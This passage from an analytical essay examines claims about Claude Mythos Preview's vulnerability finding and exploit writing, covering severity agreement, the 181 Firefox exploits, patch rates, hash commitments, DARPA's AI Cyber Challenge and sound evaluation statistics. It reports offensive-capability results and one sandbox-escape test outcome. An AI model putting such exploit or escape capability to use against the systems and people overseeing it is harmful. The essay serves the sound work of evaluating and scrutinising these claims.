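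Anthropic's public dashboard showed exact agreement on 88.0% of 1,868 findings by 2 November, an apparent recovery, but this comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report. Outside firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, more than three times as many. In May, the model had rated 493 real findings high or critical that reviewers rated lower. The November comparison contains only 57 such findings, so most of the 493 seem to be missing from it, perhaps because Anthropic gives less serious bugs a lower priority for reporting. The 88% figure therefore has a denominator problem of the kind described earlier, since it leaves out many of the cases where the model rated a bug too highly. The 198 reports from April may have had the same problem, but there is no way to tell.

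The average also hides a weakness in the most important category:

| Model's rating | Findings | Firms gave the same rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) |

The overall rate is good because most findings are in the "high" row. When the model rated a bug critical, the firms agreed only a little over half the time, and they usually rated the others high. In total, they rated 189 of the findings critical, so the April estimate of over a thousand critical bugs looks too high for open-source software. The estimate also included closed-source products, which the dashboard doesn't cover, so it can't be checked in full.

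The claim to have found thousands of real flaws has held up better. By 22 May, outside firms had confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 candidates they had reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The November total of 6,009 includes duplicates, flaws found by other Claude models and flaws found since April. Even with those included, the total makes it likely that Mythos Preview had found thousands of real flaws by April, though nobody outside Anthropic could have known that at the time.

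Press coverage sometimes got the denominator wrong too. Help Net Security reported that the 23,019 candidates came from 281 projects, or about 82 per project. But a dashboard passage quoted by Openwall (2026) shows that 281 is the number of projects to which Anthropic had reported bugs. The model had scanned more than 1,000 projects, so the average was at most about 23.

Most candidates have not yet been reviewed. Between May and November the firms reviewed about 27 a day, and at that pace the remaining 31,590 would take over three years. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, expects other researchers using AI to find many of the same flaws in the meantime.

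### Why so few patches?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" in the data, because maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities. Schneier also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking to be trusted.

Anthropic had offered three explanations in May: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

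The first explanation has weakened with time. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and by 2 November it knew of 629 patches across all the flaws it had ever reported. Even if every one of those patches was for a flaw reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports had no known patch after more than five months. Excluding duplicate reports would lower that share somewhat. Overworked maintainers, unannounced fixes, or bugs that are real but not very important could all explain this. The low patch rate is therefore poor evidence that the findings were false, but somewhat better evidence that many of them were not urgent.

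### Fifteen sealed documents

Anthropic tried to make its secret findings checkable later by publishing cryptographic commitments. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. Anyone who has the document can recompute the string, but it isn't practical to recover the document from the string or to write a different document that gives the same string. Carlini and colleagues published the hashes of 15 documents, including two browser exploits, a way past a phone's lock screen, and reports on three flaws in cryptography libraries. They promised to link to each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

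This stops Anthropic from writing the documents later and claiming to have had them in April. But Carlini and colleagues note that the documents could be empty. Even if each of the fifteen described a serious flaw, they couldn't confirm a count of thousands.

In mid-July the post still listed all 15 hashes and linked to none of the documents. The deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement was 20 August, so the documents were not necessarily late. The November dashboard describes flaws that resemble some of the sealed ones, such as a memory error in Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines, but it doesn't mention the April hashes. Its entries use a longer type of hash, so readers can't match them to the April hashes without the original documents. The public record is therefore not enough to confirm that Anthropic has kept its promise.

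The dashboard's ledger is a much larger commitment, with 7,349 hashes. Anthropic says each published finding includes the exact text that was hashed, so anyone can check that the text hasn't changed. About 95 CVE records are already public. The ledger covers only open-source software. Several major operating systems and browsers are wholly or partly closed-source, so the April claim about them still rests mostly on Anthropic's word.

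### 181 exploits from a handful of bugs

The most quoted number from April is Claude Mythos Preview's 181 working exploits for Firefox, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes the test behind this number in its system card. Opus 4.6 had earlier found a set of crashes in Firefox 147, which the researchers sorted into 50 categories. In each run, they gave the model the whole set and told it to start from one category. The model had to choose a promising bug and write an exploit that copied a secret file. The researchers ran the test five times for each category, or 250 times in all. Full control earned one point and a controlled crash earned half a point.

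The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser. A success was therefore only part of what a real attacker would need, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote.

Anthropic noticed that almost every successful run had used the same two bugs, whichever category it started from. It repeated the test without them. The system card gives the scores in charts, and a web page called *Firefox 147* transcribes them:

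| Model | Full control, all bugs | Full or partial, all bugs | Full control, without the two | Full or partial, without the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

The 72.4% score represents 181 successful runs out of 250. If those runs were independent samples of Firefox bugs, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. But removing two bugs lowered the score by 68 points. The margin of error describes how much the score might vary if Anthropic reran the test with the same bugs. It is a poor guide to results on another version of Firefox with different bugs, because the test has only a few useful data points for that purpose. Anthropic counts four different bugs that Mythos Preview could exploit to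 gain full control, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

The figure of 181 therefore measures how reliably the model exploited the best bugs available, and the figure of four measures how many bugs it could exploit. Both are informative, but some readers mistook the first for the second. Opus 4.6 had found the Firefox bugs, and the 181 successes were mostly repeated exploits of two of them, but Schneier on Security described Mythos as turning vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks.

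flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the harshest critique, concludes from the 4.4% that Mythos Preview is no better than Sonnet 4.6 once the two bugs are gone. This goes too far. If the second test also had 250 runs, the scores for full control correspond to 11 successes against two. With equally good models and independent runs, a gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time. The runs share bugs, so the real evidence is weaker than that, but the partial successes point the same way. Mythos Preview achieved at least a controlled crash in 85.2% of runs, and Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%. The test was also tilted against Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had removed the bugs that it exploited best.

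Repeatedly choosing the same two bugs is also sensible, since an attacker needs only one that works. But the drop to 4.4% shows that the model's reliability depended on having an unusually good bug to work with.

flyingpenguin makes another statistical complaint, about Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each challenge and the other models 30 times, which flyingpenguin thinks favoured Mythos Preview. Fewer runs make pass@1 noisier, but they don't raise it on average.

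### Stronger evidence on exploits

Other tests counted separate bugs, which makes them better evidence of breadth. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. The model may have remembered some of these flaws, since it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave it recent security patches and asked it to attack the unpatched software. It wrote working exploits for eight of 18 Firefox patches and eight of 21 Windows kernel patches. With only 18 Firefox patches, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 69%, but eight of 18 is still much more useful than 181 for predicting how the model would do on the next patch.

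In June Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Many of the scores came from the models' developers, but the lead also appears on ExploitGym, which academic researchers designed.

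Epoch AI also explains why some early comparisons found no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some testers had an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as capable as GPT-5.5, whereas Glasswing's partners received a much stronger version in April. Strong models also scored near the maximum on several of the benchmarks, so the scores couldn't distinguish between them.

According to Anthropic's system card, outside testers found that an early version of the model could complete an attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated network that imitated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The simulated networks had weak security and no active defenders. Anthropic published these failures alongside the successes, which weakens the charge of selective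 reporting.

The UK AI Security Institute later tested the April version, which was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. It completed the harder one in three of ten attempts, and Epoch AI notes that every other model had failed all ten. In a comparison with any one of those models, a gap of three to zero would arise by chance about one time in five. But the result fits the rest of the evidence, and the institute has no product to sell. These tests measure whether a model can break into a network, so they provide only indirect evidence about finding unknown flaws in code.

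### Discovery on a fixed budget

It is harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was also a leap in finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major software organisations, which rose sharply after April. In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the announcement.

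(Even this comparison depends on a moving baseline. An earlier version from Epoch AI put June at more than 3.5 times the old record. Later changes to the CVE data raised that record from about 440 to 490, which cut the ratio to a little over three.)

The rise is real, but it could reflect more searching as well as a better model. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI started a similar programme. If organisations spent five times as much on searching, they might have found several times as many flaws even with the older models. Nobody has published what the 21 organisations spent before and after April, so the two causes can't be separated. Epoch AI therefore considers the gain in discovery on a fixed budget unclear.

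One of Anthropic's own tests comes closer to a fair comparison. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at the third and fourth, and ten at the fifth, which means full control of the program.

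Every model had one run per starting point, so extra attempts can't explain the gap. But according to flyingpenguin, Mythos Preview's list price was five times that of Opus 4.6. If the two models used similar numbers of tokens, five runs of Opus 4.6 would have cost the same as one of Mythos Preview, and might have produced as many minor crashes. Five runs would have been less likely to match the ten cases of full control, since Opus 4.6 reached the third level only once. The test also mixes finding a flaw with exploiting it, so it is stronger evidence for the skill that was already well established.

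The most striking result from outside Anthropic comes from Firefox. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as in the earlier project with Opus 4.6. In April, flyingpenguin had complained that no Glasswing partner had confirmed any finding, and Mozilla's fixes answer that complaint. Mozilla's engineers recall in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that only months earlier, AI-written bug reports to open-source projects had mostly been plausible-looking nonsense.

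Mythos Preview also searched after Opus 4.6 had already removed some of the bugs, which should have made its task harder. But Mozilla also credits "other AI models", and the comparison doesn't control for the amount of searching. The 271 fixes are strong evidence that the new effort found many real flaws, but they don't show how many Opus 4.6 would have found with the same effort.

The result for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, looks very different. Scans by several AI tools had already led to hundreds of fixes in its code. Mythos Preview then reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the maintainers accepted one, which they rated low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, although the maintainers classed one of them as a bug that wasn't a vulnerability. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than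 the earlier tools.

One scan can't show that the earlier tools had probably found everything Mythos Preview could have found, as Epoch AI infers. The maintainers didn't run the scan themselves and don't know what it cost, and another scan might have found different flaws. It is also unclear how many serious flaws were left in such heavily tested code, and if there were almost none, even a model that could find every flaw would report very little.

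## Study designs that prevent or expose overstatement

The searches that people compare to judge Mythos Preview had different targets and budgets, so it is hard to determine after the fact how much better the model was at finding flaws. Researchers who build fuzzers had the same problem years earlier, and their experience shows which study designs help.

### The precedent from fuzzing

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found a problem in the evaluation of every one. Seventeen didn't report the number of runs per fuzzer, which was probably one. To see whether this mattered, Klees and colleagues used over 50,000 CPU hours to compare the popular fuzzer AFL with a newer variant, AFLFast.

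On one program, a single AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found around 800. Comparing only those two runs would have favored the wrong tool, because the medians of 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. The time limit also affected which tool was ahead. With different starting files, AFLFast led by four crashes to none after six hours, but AFL led by 14 to eight after 24 hours. Counting crashes was also misleading, because on another program AFL's usual method treated 57,142 crashing inputs as distinct when nine patches fixed them all.

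Klees and colleagues recommended repeated trials with a statistical test, runs of at least 24 hours, several sets of starting files, and scoring fuzzers by the known bugs they find. Three years later, *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that none of the studies it examined had followed all of this advice or used 30 trials.

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023. Longer runs had become normal, and 56% of the papers included at least one 24-hour experiment. But 55% used fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment, 63% used no statistical test, and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty.

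With very few trials, a statistical test may be unable to show a significant difference. Suppose a team runs each of two fuzzers three times, and every run of the new one beats every run of the old one. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them put the three best results in the same group. The usual rank-based test therefore gives a p-value of 10%, which is the lowest possible with three runs each and still above the conventional 5% threshold.

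The papers' CVE claims were often doubtful. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 papers:

| Status | CVEs |
| --- | --- |
| Valid, and fixed or acknowledged by the developers | 145 (43%) |
| Reserved, with no public details | 88 (26%) |
| Ignored by the project | 69 (20%) |
| Invalid or disputed | 37 (11%) |

The 43% figure may be too low, since some of the reserved CVEs are probably valid. If all the reserved CVEs are excluded, 58% were valid. One paper had six CVE IDs for a single bug that the maintainers never acknowledged. Another claimed seven vulnerabilities in browser engines, all of which the developers had rejected.

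Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and couldn't fully confirm the claims they tested. One fuzzer, FuzzJIT, had reportedly covered 16% to 33% more code than a competing fuzzer, but in their tests it covered 2% to 12% less. They chose these eight papers because something in the evaluations had caught their attention, so the failures don't show how common such problems are.

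### Four designs and what each one blocks

| Design | Overstatement it blocks |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden test set, scored once | Tuning the agent on the scored tasks |
| Selection rule and budget registered beforehand | Choosing the best run, measure or stopping point afterwards |
| Full log of runs and configurations | Leaving out failures |
| Blind search of new code, with a control on the same budget | Crediting the AI for easy targets, remembered answers or heavy spending |

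A hidden test set works best when someone outside the team holds it and scores the agent only once. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will start with models that handle images and text.

Registration means publishing a dated plan before the first scored run. For the invented agent in the first section, the plan might specify one configuration, ten runs at each of 20 tasks, pass@1 as the main result, and time-outs counted as failures. The team could still report its pass@10 of 60%, but readers would know that it had committed to pass@1, which was 20%, as the main result. The team could also drop a broken task, but readers would see that it decided to do so after publishing the plan. A plan for an open-ended search can specify the programs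 to search, the budget and the stopping rule, even though it can't list the bugs in advance.

A log is most useful if the software numbers each run before it starts, because deleting a failure then leaves a gap in the numbering. Each entry should include the configuration, the outcome and the cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ask for the date, because companies sometimes change a model without renaming it or announcing the change. Readers can calculate pass@1, pass@k and the cost per vulnerability found from a complete log.

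In a blind search, two systems examine the same new code on the same budget, and nobody knows where the bugs are. Ideally, the people who check the reports don't know which system wrote them. One system serves as the control, which could be a fuzzer, an older model, or the same model in a plainer scaffold, depending on which part of the system the team wants to credit.

Schloegel and colleagues ran a control experiment on DARWIN, a prize-winning fuzzer that uses simulated evolution to decide how to alter its inputs. They replaced the evolved choices with random ones and found no statistically significant difference. DARWIN beat older fuzzers on some programs, but there was no good evidence that evolution was the reason.

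### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a US defence research agency, combined several of these designs in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems, which had about 143 hours to find and patch flaws in 53 versions of real open-source projects without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models.

The teams had not seen the challenges. The three unscored exhibition rounds in which they tested their systems used a separate set. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written and inspired by old bugs, so they knew what there was to find. To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it. DARPA had also fixed scoring rules in advance that penalised wrong submissions. A system lost 6% of its points on a challenge if half its submissions were right, and 13% if 40% were.

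*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results using the organisers' data. Several competitors, including members of the winning team, co-wrote it. The paper reports that the team Theori would have finished second without the penalty for incorrect submissions, but came third because only 62% of its proofs and 32% of its patches were right.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

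Even these results are easy to misread. The 86% is the combined score of seven systems, one of which proved only a single flaw. DARPA first announced 77% because it thought 70 flaws had been planted, and the rate rose when it corrected the total to 63. Its article also describes the 68% patch rate as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all 63. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

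DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports total spending of $359,000 and a cost of about $152 per success, where a success can be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on a warning, or a report that links these together. Those figures imply about 2,360 successes, but if each success counted once per team, the total would have been under 2,000 even if every team had found and patched everything. The $152 figure may therefore count duplicates (one malfunctioning system produced over 1,200 proofs of the same flaw) or leave out some of the spending. Dividing the total spending by the 72 different flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw, although that money also paid for the patches.

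Zhang, Park and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws as a control. It triggered 34 of the 63, including 30 of 40 in C code but only four of 23 in Java. The competing systems found 54 flaws, of which fuzzing alone triggered 32 and missed 22. This comparison favours the fuzzer, because the researchers ran it only on test programs that could reach a planted flaw and counted a flaw if any of three runs triggered it. These 22 finds are therefore good evidence that the language models helped. But 15 of them came from tasks that showed the system which code had recently changed, which is a substantial hint.

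The final ranking is weaker evidence of skill. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored almost 80% more than the runner-up, but Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gaps in score to reliability. Two strong systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one large project filled their disks. Such failures matter to a user, but they don't show that the systems' methods for finding flaws were worse.

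When organisers plant flaws, they know the total and can calculate what share a system finds. That can't show what share of natural flaws the system would find, because the organisers chose how many to plant and how hard to make them. Schloegel and colleagues warn that artificial bugs are often too easy for fuzzers. Three of the competition's planted flaws were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", which programmers don't ordinarily leave in their code. The competition also scored only projects with suitable test programs, so its results show little about how well systems find logic bugs that trigger no detector.

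Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25 real flaws that the systems found, more than DARPA's early figure of 18. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed, so there is no way to calculate a detection rate for them. A study that includes both planted and real flaws can report a detection rate for the planted ones and also show that its systems work on real ones.

### Reporting a curve instead of the best score

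A team that tries many configurations can report how its best score depends on the number tried. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a curve that shows the expected best score after trying one configuration, two, three and so on. In one of their language experiments, a simple statistical method did better than a neural network when fewer than ten configurations were tried, and worse when more were tried. Comparing only the two methods' highest scores would have hidden the simple method's advantage in small searches.

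If a team has tested B configurations and put their scores in order, from V(1), the lowest, to V(B), the highest, then

expected best of n = the sum over j of V(j) × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

The fraction is the share of all groups of n configurations in which the jth score is the highest. If every score is either 0 or 1, this becomes the pass@k formula.

This version comes from Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. Dodge and colleagues' original formula allows the same configuration to appear twice in a group, which makes its estimates too low on average. Suppose five configurations score 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 60%:

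| Configurations tried | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 47.6% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 53.1% | 57.0% |
| 5 | 54.6% | 60.0% |

A team that published only the 60% would hide the fact that someone trying one of these configurations at random should expect 42%.

The method assumes that the team picked its configurations at random, so it doesn't describe a team that reads its failures and writes a better prompt each time. It also can't predict what a sixth configuration would add. The scores on the curve partly reflect luck, so the team still needs to run a final test of the chosen configuration on held-out tasks.

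The curve also needs error bars. Tang and colleagues found that the bootstrap, a common way to calculate them, gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 70% of the time at 20 configurations. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) presents a method whose intervals contain the true value as often as stated.

### Error bars for repeated runs

Ten runs at each of 20 tasks are not 200 independent pieces of evidence. The hypothetical agent succeeded in 40 of its 200 runs, a rate of 20%. The textbook formula treats the runs as independent and gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which is wrong for either of the questions a reader might ask.

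The score's standard error is about 2 points for repeat runs on the same 20 tasks, because most of the tasks are either easy or impossible. To estimate how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind, the team should treat the tasks as the sample. It should average the ten runs for each task, take the standard deviation of the 20 averages, and divide by √20. This gives a standard error of 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 35%.

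More runs per task would barely help with the second question. Unlimited runs would only reduce the standard error from 7.0 to about 6.7 points, whereas using 80 tasks instead of 20 would halve it. If several tasks come from one project, the team should use the project as the unit of analysis. To compare two agents, the team can calculate the difference between their scores on each task and apply the same method to those differences.

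NIST's AI 800-3 recommends a more flexible approach, generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how hard each task is and how much each source of variation contributes. NIST tried the approach on 22 AI models across three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Those benchmarks covered general knowledge and reasoning, so the gain may differ for security tests.

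### What NIST AI 800-2 asks for

Under NIST's AI 800-2, the voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks, evaluators should define their objective and then select benchmarks that meet it, according to a comment from Princeton University. Stating the objective makes it much easier to notice when a pass@10 score is used to make a claim about single runs. According to the same comment, accuracy isn't enough, and evaluators should make reliability an objective too. For vulnerability finding, that would mean reporting how consistently an agent finds a flaw, as well as whether it ever does.

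AI 800-2 may matter more for agents than its title suggests. NAAIMES (2026), the international network's document on elicitation, refers readers to it, among other sources, for questions about agents, such as how to design a scaffold.

### Limits in practice

Hidden tests don't stay useful for long. DARPA is releasing the competition's challenges, which helps researchers but also lets future teams tune their systems on them and future models train on them. A test can also leak before anyone publishes it. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 collections of real bugs used to test automated patching and found that most had at least one of the weaknesses they describe. Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from catching mistakes such as DARPA's miscount.

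Blind searches of new code produce evidence that researchers can't publish straight away. The competition's organisers are withholding details of the real flaws until the maintainers fix them or, usually, 90 days pass. Until then, readers can't check the most interesting results.

Logs can be incomplete even in a well-funded study. The teams in DARPA's final chose which records to upload, so Zhang, Park and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a system had failed to find a flaw or had crashed. Teams in this field still rarely register their study plans, and a team could register several and publicise only the one that worked. A public registry would at least let readers find the others.

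### A checklist for reading a published claim

1. Is the claim about a single run, a budget of many runs, the yield of a whole campaign, or performance on new software?
2. How many runs did each task or program get, and what did all of them cost, including the failures?
3. What confirmed that the flaws were real, and how many reports were false or duplicates?
4. Is the headline number an average, a pass@k score or the best result, and did the team choose that measure before seeing the scores?
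5. Which runs, programs and configurations are missing from the total?
6. Could the team have tuned its agent on the scored tasks, or could the model have seen the answers?
7. What did an older model or an ordinary tool find in the same code on the same budget?
8. Do the error bars treat the tasks as the sample, or do they count every run as independent?
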